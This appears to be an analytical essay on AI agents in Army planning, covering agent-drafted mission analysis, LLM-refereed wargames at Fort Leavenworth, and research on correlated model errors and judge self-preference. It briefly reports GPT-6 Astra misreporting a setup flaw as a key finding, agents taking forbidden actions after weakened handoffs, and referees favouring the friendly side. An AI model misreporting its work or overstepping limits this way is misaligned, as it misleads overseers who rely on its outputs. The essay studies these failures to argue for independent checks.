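These rates cover things that pilots repeated wrongly, but pilots much more often leave something out. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) used a strict count and found an omission in 67.4% of pilots' responses and a wrong readback in only 4.0%. Similarly, about two thirds of the errors in Kaplan's test on facts that people needed were answers of "unknown". An omission is harder to catch than a wrong statement because the listener has to remember the missing fact without hearing anything to object to.

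Shattuck's battalion commanders caught errors about as well as air traffic controllers. Shattuck and Woods count 21 of the 32 responses as failures of understanding, and the commanders rejected 15 of those, or 71%. They had a videotape and had already given their own answers, advantages a commander doesn't have in an ordinary confirmation brief. An order also contains far more than a clearance, and in the 1996 tapes, pilots made errors in 0.7% of readbacks when the message had one piece of information and in 3.6% when it had five. But a battalion commander has several minutes for each subordinate, while a controller has other aircraft to handle, so these rates are a rough guide at best.

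### A correct repetition of a wrong order

Air traffic controllers sometimes give the wrong instruction, and when the pilot repeats it correctly, the controller can notice the mistake. Cardosi and colleagues found 73 reports from 1991 to 1996 in which the controller missed it, or 18% of the communication errors in their 386 reports. In about a third of the 73, aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. The reports can't be used to calculate how often controllers catch such mistakes, because people seldom file one when the controller notices in time. They do show that people can miss their own mistake when it is repeated to them, even when it is one short instruction they gave a few seconds earlier.

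These controllers also knew what they had meant to say. A controller who intends one altitude and gives another can compare the readback with the intended altitude. The battalion commander in the river-crossing example meant to order the 0330 departure, which was the wrong time, so even with perfect attention he would not catch the error when the company commanders repeated it. The brief tests whether they understood the order, and they did.

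Commanders can ask for more than this. In *I Don't Know What I've Said*, Crissman (2022) recalls taking an 850-soldier task force into Anbar Province, Iraq, in 2007. Before a large operation to clear a city, he wanted several ways to confirm that his leaders had the same understanding and to find the areas of greatest risk while he refined the plan. A backbrief can reveal those risks when subordinates add information of their own, such as a reconnaissance report or experience of the road.

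### An agent on one side of the conversation

Agents can now write either the order or the briefback. If an agent drafts the battalion order and the company commanders brief it back in person, the battalion commander may recognise from their words that the draft distorted the intent, because the intent is still the commander's own. This works best if the commander wrote down or spoke the intent before reading the draft. A commander who skimmed and approved the draft may have adopted its wording, and then has little to compare the briefs with. The commander never had a travel time to compare, because that calculation was left to the staff.

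Using an agent also changes how questions about a calculation get answered. If a company commander asks why the column leaves at 0330, the young officer who worked out the time can say he assumed 20 kilometres an hour for the whole route, and somebody will probably object. If an agent worked it out, the operations officer has to find its working or ask it again. If the agent recorded its assumptions, it can give the speed it used. Otherwise, it may generate a plausible reason that played no part in the original calculation.

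A stronger model is less likely to apply a road speed to a forest track, and it may well find the mistake if asked to check the order. But this depends on having a document that identifies the track as a track. If the only terrain overlay shows a road, a better model will calculate the same 90 minutes more reliably.

If the company commander has an agent draft the backbrief from the battalion's order file, the slides will agree with the order because the agent made them from it. Chen and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE have designed a system for control towers that makes a similar comparison. Speech recognition software would turn the controller's instruction and the pilot's readback into text and raise an alert if they differed or if the readback was missing. The system could catch a misheard runway because the pilot repeats what they heard. It would not raise an alert if the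 pilot correctly repeated a wrong instruction, and it would be useless if the readback were copied from the instruction.

A backbrief drafted this way is close to such a copy, so the battalion commander loses the signs of misunderstanding that can appear when people explain a plan themselves, such as a wrong time, a forgotten task or a long pause. A weak model might leave an error in the slides that starts a useful discussion. A strong model removes such errors, so the brief sounds better and the battalion commander learns even less about what the company commander understands. To show what they understand, company commanders would have to put the slides away and answer questions about a blocked track or an early success without consulting an agent.

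An agent could help more by writing those questions. In Shattuck's experiment, an investigator had to read every battalion and company order to invent situations in which the task failed but the intent still applied. An executive officer preparing for a battle seldom has time for that. A capable model could read the five orders in minutes and propose ten situations, and the executive officer could discard the unrealistic ones. The commander would still have to answer the questions first, without help.

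### A corps headquarters run by one officer

Instructors at the Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, have tried using an AI agent as the higher headquarters. Thad Weist, who teaches tactics there, describes the trial in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). For two weeks, 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division, which had to cross a river and pass another force through its lines. A single Medical Service officer, with limited experience of targeting and of planning reconnaissance, played the corps above them. The faculty gave this officer a language model on the Vantage data platform. The model drew on two collections of documents, one with Army doctrine and the corps order, the other with the division's own briefing slides, reconnaissance plan and target lists.

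The model produced intelligence updates, estimates of damage to the enemy, and daily reports on all three divisions in the scenario. When the faculty had a neighbouring division fall 12 hours behind, the model generated two new questions for the intelligence staff about a possible gap between the units. Shattuck used this kind of surprise, and with an agent one inexperienced officer can supply it every day. Weist reports that summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, now averaged 20 and included updated commander's intent.

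The trial shows that the arrangement keeps a division staff busy. Weist does not compare these students with a class that had a human corps staff, or count the errors in the model's products. He warns of invented damage reports, automation bias and "voluminous but shallow products". An invented damage report does limited harm in an exercise because the enemy is simulated.

The harm is greater if a staff treats briefing back to such a headquarters as a check. A human corps commander has a purpose that the written order may express well or badly, and a division that has misread the order can find out by explaining its plan to the commander. The model has only the order and the documents in its two collections. It can point out that a plan conflicts with the order, and a strong model would do this better than a tired staff officer. But unless someone has told it what the corps commander wanted,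 it can't point out that the order fails to express it.

The division's slides were among the model's sources. If a slide gave a wrong location for a crossing site, the corps update could repeat it, and the division would then receive its own mistake from a higher headquarters. The operators also fed the model's own summaries back to it for reference. By the third day it was projecting the enemy's moves five days ahead, so an error in an early summary could have carried over into those forecasts. Weist reports no case of this, and a model that tracked the origin of each fact could reduce the risk. The medical officer was badly placed to spot such an error because he or she was not an expert in fires or intelligence.

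Weist suggests that battalions could use the same method to wargame in garrison without waiting for a real higher headquarters. A battalion would have an advantage over the students because its real brigade commander is usually in the same garrison. The brigade commander could spend half an hour writing down what the battalion should do if its neighbour fell 12 hours behind, then compare that with the battalion's answer.

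## A mission analysis brief written by four agents

In April 2026, two months before the corps headquarters article, Thad Weist and a student, Major Skyler Kepley, published *Enhancing Mission Analysis* in Small Wars Journal. It describes an experiment on an earlier stage of planning, in which fourteen students at the Command and General Staff College did mission analysis by hand while two students did it with agents. Weist and Kepley wanted to know whether agents could match a human staff's products, and whether an agent could stand in for an expert the staff lacked.

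The fourteen worked from the base order, its annexes, the commander's guidance and the field manuals, with very little help from AI. The other two built their agents on Vantage. They first considered one agent for each staff function, such as intelligence or supply, but used three instead and later added a fourth to write the slides.

| Agent | What it read | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Overall Agent | All the scenario documents, doctrine, the commander's guidance | An estimate for each staff function, plus tasks, constraints, facts, assumptions, shortfalls and risks |
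| Intelligence agent | The base order, the intelligence annex, intelligence doctrine | Descriptions of the ground and the enemy, intelligence gaps, a plan for collecting information |
| Combined Agent | The output of the Overall and intelligence agents | Timeline, problem statement, mission statement, criteria for comparing COAs |
| MA Brief Agent | Only what the other agents had written | The slides |

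The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which is far behind the models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote their instructions, a choice meant to avoid bias. This may have improved the wording of the instructions, but it was not a check on the facts the agents produced.

The human staff took about 5 hours and the agent team took 2, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. The human staff's listed times add up to 5.5 hours, so the 5-hour figure seems to leave out a half-hour rehearsal. Weist and Kepley list no time for rehearsing or checking the agents' brief. The saving in labour is larger than the saving in time. If all fourteen students worked throughout, they spent about 70 person-hours, compared with four for the pair with agents.

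### What 60% equivalence measures

Weist and Kepley rated the agents' brief by how closely it matched the human one, with 100% for an exact match. It scored 60% overall and 90% without the slides that relied on graphics. The intelligence part scored 30%, because the agent described obstacles and enemy positions accurately in words but could not draw them on a map. Weist and Kepley judged the agents' problem and mission statements clearer and more concise than the students'.

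The 90% leaves out the graphic slides, which may be a large part of the brief. Assuming the 60% is an average over slides, they made up a third of the brief if they scored nothing and half if they scored 30%. This is a rough estimate because Weist and Kepley do not explain how they combined the scores.

A larger problem is that equivalence does not measure errors. The agents' score should fall if they wrote a better mission statement than the students, and rise if both teams made the same mistake. For example, if both had planned the northern march to the bridge and mistaken the forest track for a road, both briefs would give 90 minutes for the march, and the agents would get full marks for that line.

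The students' brief was not an answer key either. Weist and Kepley did not score it for accuracy, and Scudder's NTC records show how often staffs get mission analysis wrong. Reference documents in medicine have the same problem. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 reference notes of medical consultations against the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. They built their answer key from the transcripts instead. A staff college could do the same by listing every task, constraint and deadline in the order and its annexes, then counting how many each brief got right. Without such a count, nobody can tell which of the two briefs had more errors.

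### What the commander approves

The mission analysis brief mainly informs the commander, so it is not one of the five checkpoints, but it also works as a check. Staff officers summarise their findings and discuss facts and assumptions with the commander. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, the commander approves the mission statement and the critical information requirements (the questions the commander most needs answered to make decisions) during the brief or soon after it. The commander's intent, the planning guidance and the second warning order follow.

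Until then, an agent's mission statement is a draft that any staff officer can change. Afterwards it is the commander's, and the companies start preparing for the mission. This is usually when an agent's mistake first becomes official, although a commander who wants to send scouts out early may approve the information requirements before the brief.

A mistake approved at this brief is hard to find later by comparing COAs. Doctrine requires the mission statement to include every essential task, meaning one the unit must carry out to succeed. If the agents miss one, the staff may design all its COAs without it, and the decision brief then compares plans that all omit it. The Combined Agent also proposed the criteria for that comparison.

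Human staffs often do mission analysis poorly too. In the Army monograph *Mission Analysis*, Loffert argued that staffs were not giving commanders what they needed to write a useful intent and guidance. Pitts, who spent years as an observer at the Army's training center in Germany, writes in *Planning* (2025) that inexperienced staffs spend most of mission analysis recording what the commander already knows from the higher order. Told to cross a river, they write "conduct river crossing" in the task list without asking where the banks and approaches could take a bridge. Weist and Kepley call the agents' task lists robust, but a list can match the order perfectly and still lack that analysis.

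### Errors and gaps in a summary of summaries

The MA Brief Agent could not check its slides against the order because it never had the order. In the river-crossing example, the Overall Agent might write that the northern march covers 30 kilometres at 20 kilometres an hour and takes 90 minutes. The Combined Agent would use this to put a 0330 departure in the timeline, and the MA Brief Agent would copy the departure and arrival times onto a slide. The slide would omit the speed, the one number that someone who knew the track would question.

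Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this effect in a similar chain. One agent extracted figures from company filings, another calculated changes, a third wrote a report, and a fourth reviewed it without seeing the filings. They changed 346 figures in the first agent's output and asked GPT-4o, also without the filings, to flag suspicious claims at each stage. It caught 72.0% of the errors in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the last agent's. The biggest drop came when the second agent turned raw figures into calculations. The models were old and the errors were all numerical, so the rates may not carry over to a staff. A stronger reviewer would catch more, but without the documents it would still have to judge by plausibility, and 90 minutes is a plausible time for 30 kilometres.

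Information can also disappear. The finished brief had no risk assessment, even though the Overall Agent's duties included identifying risks. Weist and Kepley blame gaps in the instructions but do not say whether the Overall Agent left the risks out or a later agent dropped them. A commander could notice this omission because the doctrinal outline for the brief includes an initial risk assessment. If the brief had listed five risks and left out a sixth, the outline would not have revealed the omission.

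Omissions are a common fault of AI summaries in medicine. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patient charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements. Simply asking a second model to look for problems is a poor safeguard against omissions. Fox and colleagues gave model reviewers pairs of notes, one complete and one with an error. Depending on the setup, the reviewers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. The reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of notes with omissions. This approach also requires the original documents, which the MA Brief Agent lacked.

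Stronger models lose information this way too. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) tested models on text games with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight rounds and remembered everything, or a chain of eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models, including GPT-6 Astra, did worse in the chain. In the games with the largest losses, GPT-6 Astra recovered 82% of the loss and GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 70% when each note writer could read the full record of earlier rounds, with the same limit on the note.

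Mission analysis is partly different, because most of the facts are in the order from the start and a staff's summaries run to pages. The closest parallel is an implied task, which the order doesn't state and someone has to work out. Suppose the intelligence annex mentions a culvert on the forest track that can carry 15 tonnes, and the supply annex lists fuel trucks that weigh 25 tonnes. The intelligence agent never sees the supply annex. If the Overall Agent doesn't connect the two facts and leaves the weights out of its estimates, neither later agent can discover that the battalion has to strengthen the culvert.

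A summary can also keep a constraint but weaken it. The brigade might forbid artillery fire near the bridge until it approves, because it needs the bridge intact. On a slide this could become "coordinate fires near the bridge with brigade". *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented office tasks in which a reviewing agent had already found that an approval was missing. After a normal handoff, all 48 messages had weakened the requirement, and 26 of the receiving agents took a forbidden action. In another test, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero when Sun and colleagues added four items to weakened messages, all of which would fit on a constraints slide: an instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it, and what to do meanwhile.

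### What the commander can catch

A commander who has read the brigade's order will probably notice a wrong objective or arrival time. Errors in details from the annexes, such as the state of a forest track, are easier to miss.

Maps make mistakes easier to catch. Pitts recalls an operations officer in Germany who pointed on the map to a firing position for Pitts's tank company, and Pitts noticed a large hill between it and the objective. He might have missed the hill if the officer had only described the position in a sentence. The graphics that the agents could not draw, and that the 90% figure leaves out, are therefore among a commander's best ways to catch a mistake. A newer model may be able to draw them, and a commander could still compare its symbols with the contour lines, which come from a separate source.

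The commander's own mission analysis is the main independent check, if it starts from the order rather than the agents' summaries. Pitts observes that commanders are often absent from planning, and that even experienced ones may not know the terrain. Questioning the staff also helps less, because two people who generated a whole staff's estimates in an hour will have read little of the material behind those estimates.

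The strengths of this check are that the commander is in the room and can reject the brief, and that the agents could produce a new one in an hour or less. Later corrections are harder to make. Pitts calls hard questions at a confirmation brief or backbrief "inconvenient but fixable" and questions at the rehearsal awkward, although the staff can still issue a change to the order.

The agents' speed also makes it easy to redo work built on an error, but only if someone corrects the error at its source. If the operators change 90 minutes to three hours on the slide alone, the Overall Agent's estimate keeps the old figure, and the staff may use that estimate to draft COAs. Running all four agents again would spread the correction but might also change the wording of parts the commander had already approved, so someone would have to compare the two versions.

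### The reply to critics

Weist and Kepley consider the objections that staffs may accept fluent output too readily, that junior officers may lose their skills, and that a coherent product may hide disagreements that a human staff would have argued out. They reply that human checking and training in how to instruct agents reduce these risks, and that "the same healthy skepticism applied to any staff recommendation" preserves the necessary friction.

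Much of the friction in a human staff comes before the brief, for example when a supply officer objects to a road and the operations officer has to respond. Anyone who is skeptical at the brief is questioning a finished product. If the Overall Agent and the intelligence agent had disagreed about the road, the Combined Agent could have settled it without any person noticing. Weist and Kepley also report that the agents exposed hidden assumptions, which would be a gain, but they give no example.

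Their experiment did not test whether commanders would be skeptical of the brief, since nobody planted an error in it or recorded which slides a commander questioned. Weist and Kepley report the missing risk assessment as part of their comparison with the human brief, which a battalion using agents to save time would not have. In a study reported by Medical Economics, most primary care physicians missed serious errors when they reviewed patient messages drafted by AI.

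In a June article on the corps headquarters, Weist goes beyond ordinary skepticism and calls for validation protocols, doctrinal safeguards, and human oversight.

Other students at the college did challenge an agent's judgment. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a group without an intelligence officer that used Claude, a commercial model, to work out which of five courses of action an enemy was following. They gave it all the scenario documents and told it to cite its sources and to stop and ask when information was missing or contradictory. The students debated its assessments as 40 reports came in, and noticed that it gave less weight than they did to bridging equipment on one enemy route. They kept their own view and let Claude continue with its assessment as a contrary opinion.

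Noll and McConnell do not report whose weighting was right, so the case doesn't show that the students corrected an error. The students had no special expertise, but they could give a specific reason for disagreeing with the agent because they had seen the same reports. Someone who sees only the MA Brief Agent's slides doesn't have that kind of evidence. If each line cited its source paragraph, an officer could look up a doubtful entry in the order. An agent with the original documents could supply those citations, but they would not expose a mistake in the documents themselves.

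## Wargames refereed by a language model at Fort Leavenworth

Once the commander has approved the mission analysis, the staff develops courses of action and wargames them. Students at the Command and General Staff College have also tried using a language model for part of the wargame. In two trials, they entered their own units' actions for a turn, and the model generated the enemy's response and the outcome, including the losses on each side. The model thus did much of the work of the intelligence officer, who normally plays the enemy, and the executive officer, who normally referees.

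The referee's job matters more for catching errors. Stephen Downes-Martin, who chaired a working group on the validity of wargames, calls the referee the "dominant player" rather than a neutral controller, because the referee decides how moves turn out and so controls the reality that everyone else sees. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) applies this argument to AI models that grade open-ended work. If the referee lets the battalion reach the river bridge at 0500, everyone plays the rest of the wargame with the wrong travel time.

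### A long prompt and a short one

Weist, Kepley and a third officer, Major Braxton Musgrove, described the first trial in February 2026 in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*. Their referee ran on a model comparable to GPT-4.1 that could process about a million tokens (small pieces of text) at once, enough for the operation order, the doctrinal manuals, and handbooks on what friendly and enemy units can do. Its instructions were to act as an impartial referee and analyst.

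The students wargamed two courses of action. For the first, their prompt listed every friendly action in each field, such as intelligence, artillery and supply. The outcomes consistently favoured the friendly side, and the students often had to step in. For the second, they ran two agents in parallel, one with the same kind of long prompt and the other with a short prompt giving only the main effort and the key tasks. The short prompt produced what Weist, Kepley and Musgrove call "far more realistic adjudications".

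The students suspect that the detail restricted the model's reasoning. An explanation that fits equally well is that the model credited each listed action as if it would go as planned, since a long prompt describes the friendly plan fully and the enemy's hardly at all. The basic scoring rule in Epstein's exercise does this explicitly, raising a player's chance of success for each argument in favour and lowering it for each argument against, within limits. To separate the two explanations, the students would have needed a third agent with an equally long list of enemy actions.

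The students called the outcome "realistic" because they found it plausible, since they had no real battle or separate simulation to compare it with. The difference between the prompts also matters for the decision brief, because a COA refereed with a generous prompt will look better than one refereed with a strict prompt, whatever their merits. The students' corrections may have removed some of this bias, but the article does not report a replay of the first COA with the short prompt.

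The article also recommends using the model as a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find a plan's weaknesses, because it can reason "without friendly bias". The outcomes for the first COA contradict that claim. The model's instructions were to be an impartial referee and didn't ask it to try to win, and neither trial used a second agent with orders to defeat the plan.

### Three companies against five

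The main dispute of the first trial came in the third turn. A friendly battalion of three companies had to fix a defending enemy force of more than five companies, meaning hold it in place so it couldn't fight elsewhere. According to the model, the battalion finished the turn at 75% of its combat power and the enemy at 40%. If the companies on both sides were about equally strong, the battalion had lost less than one company's worth and the enemy at least three. The staff thought this was too optimistic.

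The students asked the model how it had reached the result. It cited close air support (aircraft attacking the enemy near friendly troops), attack helicopters and artillery. It had treated all three as fully available and applied the suppressive effects in its doctrinal tables. The students realised they had assumed, without saying so, that this support would achieve little. They ran the turn three more times with weaker support.

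| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly strength after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

Weist and colleagues conclude that the reruns proved the model's logic sound and exposed a hidden human assumption. Their conclusion has some support. Planners who forget their own aircraft and guns are making a real mistake, and an easy one when everyone is counting companies. The results also change in sensible ways. The score drops 10 points when only the artillery is weakened, 5 when only the air support is weakened, and 20 when both are, as one would expect if each can partly make up for the other.

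However, the reruns tested whether the outcome depended on the support, not whether it was too good, as the staff had objected. A referee that overrated every friendly action would produce the same orderly table. The input in doubt was the model's assumption that the aircraft and guns would be available and would work against this enemy at this hour. A planner might have good reasons to doubt that, such as enemy air defences or another battalion's claim on the same aircraft. Weist and colleagues don't mention anyone checking the support against the air plan or working through the tables by hand. They also don't give the enemy's strength in the reruns, although the enemy's fall to 40% was the more surprising half of the result.

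The students also had a particular reason to be suspicious. They had just watched the model favour friendly forces throughout the first COA, and the same fault could make a battalion do surprisingly well against a larger force. They had relied on their own sense of realism to decide that the short prompt was better, but when an outcome under the new method seemed unrealistic to them, they eventually accepted it. The article nevertheless calls the human "gut check" the "ultimate arbiter of realism".

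The published evidence doesn't settle which side was right, because nobody made an estimate independent of the model's inputs. The reruns are still useful for showing what the plan depends on. In them, weak support reduced the battalion's strength by 20 points. Adequate support is therefore one of the conditions that Bies says a wargame should produce, and a commander can assign someone to find out whether the battalion will have it. The reruns at Fort Leavenworth could have prompted that check, but they ended the argument instead.

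Much stronger models can also mistake a flaw in the set-up for a result. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own workplace, the research group Epoch AI. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Its conclusion followed from its data, so finding the mistake required checking the set-up as well as the results.

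### Nine turns in under three hours

The second trial took place on 12 November 2025. Two instructors, Timothy Williams and Anthony Joyce, and four students described it in *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, published in Small Wars Journal. Two groups of 16 officers acted as the headquarters of a joint task force in the Pacific. They spent three days developing courses of action and then wargamed them with an agent on Vantage that held the scenario, joint doctrine, handbooks on the enemy, and tables showing the probability that a missile destroys its target. Because language models handled maps poorly, the students laid a lettered and numbered grid over their map and gave every position as a grid square.

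In each turn, staff sections entered their units' tasks and locations in a synchronization matrix, and an operator passed the rows to the agent. The agent returned 800 to 1,200 words with a narrative, losses, new positions, fuel stocks, and suggested questions for the commander. Turns averaged 15 to 25 minutes. The groups completed nine turns in total in under three hours, plus a shorter one on chemical, biological or nuclear contamination of a supply hub. Groups that worked by hand completed at most two turns in the same period, and many completed one.

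Williams and colleagues describe this as a fivefold increase. The Army's own account, *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026), does too, but it compares the nine turns with about two per exercise day. If nine is the total for both groups, each group played four or five turns, a little over twice as many as the fastest group working by hand. That would still be a large gain for a step that most of Garcia's battalions skipped.

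In the sixth turn, the agent's output showed a critical fuel shortage at a staging base, which the officers planning supply had not noticed. This is the best evidence in either trial that a model referee can catch an error. A staff can work out in a few minutes whether a base will run out of fuel from its stocks, daily consumption and delivery schedule, but cannot calculate in the same way whether a battalion will end a fight at 75% or 55%. Williams and colleagues do not say whether the planners redid the arithmetic or what they changed in the plan.

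The officers corrected the agent in turn. They raised enemy lethality when it underestimated the size of enemy missile salvos, used the tables to correct its overly optimistic loss estimates, and forbade it to move supply units without orders. When the conversation exceeded the model's 128,000-token limit, they restored the situation with a written summary, and the agent no longer had access to anything the summary left out. A larger context window would remove much of that problem, and the referee in the first trial already had one about eight times as large.

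These corrections show that the officers were paying attention. They also show that the errors in the first trial favoured the friendly side, as did the errors in missile salvoes and losses in the second. Random errors would have favoured the enemy about half the time. Williams and colleagues write that earlier versions of the set-up, without the tables and templates, had an "unacceptable" bias towards the friendly side. Stronger models may be less biased, but a staff would have to measure that for its own model and scenario.

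The officers checked the output in what the article calls validation huddles, which lasted 60 to 90 seconds. Reading 800 to 1,200 words takes most people three to five minutes, so the officers must have read the output beforehand or skimmed it. Each turn also produced 100 to 200 data points with references to doctrine. If all 16 officers in a group split these evenly, each would have had 5 to 14 seconds per item. That is enough time to notice that too few ships have sunk, since the officers knew roughly what to expect and had a table to compare with. An incorrect fuel consumption rate or a wrong distance between two ports would be much harder to spot.

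### How many risks, and how many turns

Williams and colleagues also report that the participants with AI identified 40% more risks and branches than the groups working by hand. (A branch is a variation on the plan for use if events take a different course.) They do not say who counted, what counted as a separate risk, whether the groups had the same plans, or whether risks in the agent's output counted as identified by the participants. The groups were also unequal, because the two with AI included officers who had built the agent and who, according to Hauck, trained and guided the others.

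Taken at face value, the groups using the language model found 1.4 times as many risks as a group that played two turns by hand. But they played 4.5 times as many turns, or about 2.25 times as many if the groups split the nine turns, so they found roughly a third to two thirds as many risks per turn. Some decline is natural, because the first turns reveal the obvious problems. The count also doesn't measure whether the risks were real or whether anyone found a mistake in the plan, which is what matters for an error chain.

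The article's boldest claim is that nine turns became equivalent to 900. The group reported using hundreds of "monte carlo" iterations in each turn, which means drawing a random outcome for the same turn many times. Nine turns at a hundred iterations each gives 900. The article doesn't mention a separate program that drew the outcomes. If there was none, and the model wrote a mean and a spread into its answer, those figures were a single estimate by the model, not the result of hundreds of iterations.

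Real repetition would have some value. Epstein tested this with 378 player actions from nine games of a crisis exercise. In these games, a player claims some chance of success, the referee turns the claim into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein had models judge the same actions again with the same die rolls. When the referee started from a rulebook's target and could adjust it, a second run by the same model changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes. When the model set the target on its own, a second run changed 14% to 16%. A single ruling from a model that sets its own targets is therefore unstable, and averaging several would make it steadier. Anchoring the model to tables, as the November group did, should also help.

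Averaging can't remove an error that is the same in every run. As Epstein puts it, "Stable is not the same as right". In the article's example of the agent's output, the mean loss is 25% of friendly surface ships in an engagement, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Suppose the right expectation is 35%, because the model underestimates the enemy's salvoes. One run will usually fall between 15% and 35%, so a careful officer who sees it might still plan for 35%. The average of 100 runs will almost always fall between 24% and 26%, which is still about 10 points too low, but 35% now seems out of the question.

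The hundred draws also all test the same decision, because redrawing the outcome changes the luck but not what either side chose. In a turn played by hand, a staff learns mostly from choices, when the officer playing the enemy does something unexpected and the operations officer has to respond. The spread of outcomes helps commanders plan for bad luck, but the staff still examined only nine moves and countermoves.

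The agent could use the same computing time for runs that each change an assumption. It could list the ten figures that a plan depends on most, such as the march time, the enemy's reaction time and the availability of aircraft, and replay the turn with each one set much worse. The third-turn reruns in the first trial did this for two figures. The staff would learn from the hundred runs which of its assumptions to check.

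### Judges that share the planner's mistakes

A staff that distrusts one model might ask another to referee. Whether this helps depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this for more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set of multiple-choice questions, compared with 33% for guessing among the wrong answers. In a larger set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

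Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Two models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. A headquarters that buys a second model for an independent opinion therefore cannot tell from the company's name whether it will get one.

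In the same study, models acting as judges of other models marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given the same answer. Every judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. Judges also marked down better models on questions that the judges themselves got wrong. The study used multiple-choice questions, which differ from battles, and its models are now old. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, published in June 2026, reports that when models from two laboratories failed the same office task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells data for training and testing models, so this carries less weight than an academic study.

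Epstein's results suggest that adding a second referee may change little. Replacing Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from a different developer, changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than running the same model twice, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. The two models may have agreed because both were right, but the test can't establish whether they were. A panel of four models from four developers changed 40 of the 378 outcomes produced by the rulebook, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so the number of successful actions rose by only 8. A commander who checked whether the friendly side was winning suspiciously often would not have noticed the changes. Disagreement within the panel also failed to show which rulings were fragile in this test, although wargamers often treat it as a warning about doubtful rulings.

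A referee may also favour a plan because it wrote the plan, a bias researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answer simply because that answer is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers of similar quality. Two other models scored answers from 20 models, and only pairs whose scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten were kept. The study compared how often a model picked its own answer from such a pair with a baseline from pairs that included none of its answers. More capable models were no less biased, and some were more biased. The quality scores also came from models, although human experts' groupings agreed with the pairs about 80% of the time on deliberately hard cases.

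The size and even the direction of the bias vary by model. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings and found that, on one benchmark, the self-ratings ranged from 38% too low to 90% too high. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which a model that repeatedly rewrote a text made it more fluent and came to prefer it more strongly. Repeatedly revising a COA with an agent may likewise bias the referee toward that COA if the same model does both jobs.

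In a staff, the risk of self-preference is greatest when a model compares an agent's COA with one from the operations officer. But a referee that rates the agent's COA higher is not necessarily biased, because that COA may be better. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports on a Harvard working paper in which an AI judge preferred AI-written reviews of research papers in the large majority of cases. Former journal editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, preferred them too. The college could test whether the agent's COAs are better by having instructors compare COAs without knowing who wrote them.

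All these experiments asked models to grade answers or choose between texts. None tested whether a model refereeing a wargame gives its own plans better battlefield results, and Epstein used scripted players so that no model would rate its own developer's moves. Self-preference in a wargame is therefore a plausible inference. Shared mistakes are a firmer worry, because they can occur whenever the referee misreads the same documents in the same way as the planner, even if it doesn't recognise the plan's author.

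### When the same model wrote the plan

The accounts of the two trials don't say that a model wrote the COAs. But Weist and Kepley's mission analysis agents ran on a model about as strong as their referee, and it would be simple to connect the two on the same platform. In the river example, suppose the intelligence agent reads a terrain overlay that shows the forest track as a road. A second agent writes a northern COA that departs at 0330. The referee, running on the same model, reads the same overlay and moves the column to the bridge by 0500. A hundred repeated runs, with breakdowns and traffic jams added, give arrival times from 0455 to 0520, but the battalion would really arrive at 0630.

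The officers spend their 90 seconds on the losses, because experience has taught them to expect optimism there. The losses look reasonable for a battalion that has almost two hours to prepare for the counterattack. The northern COA then goes to the decision brief supported by a hundred runs. Unlike the hollow matrices at the training centers, its matrix includes an enemy reaction in every turn. Because the same model plays both sides, the wargame makes the error more convincing than a timetable could.

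An earlier experiment used separate systems as planner and referee. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, had versions of GPT-4 write COAs for a task force that had to cross a river by several bridges and seize an objective. The COAs then ran in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, whose engine calculated movement and damage from its own settings. A plan that relied on tanks moving faster than those settings allowed would have failed. The engine had many faults, such as an enemy that drove to fixed positions at the crossings and waited, and modified game units that stood in for real tanks. But these faults did not come from the language model, so they were unlikely to hide its mistakes. For the march to the bridge, the engine would need the track's real speed from a source other than the overlay.

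Officers can supply that kind of difference without an engine. The November group corrected the missile salvoes because its members could compare the output with a table and with their own training. The march time could be corrected in the same way if an engineer in the huddle had driven on forest tracks, or if the referee had a reconnaissance report that the planning agents had never seen. A stronger model might point out by itself that the report and the overlay disagree.

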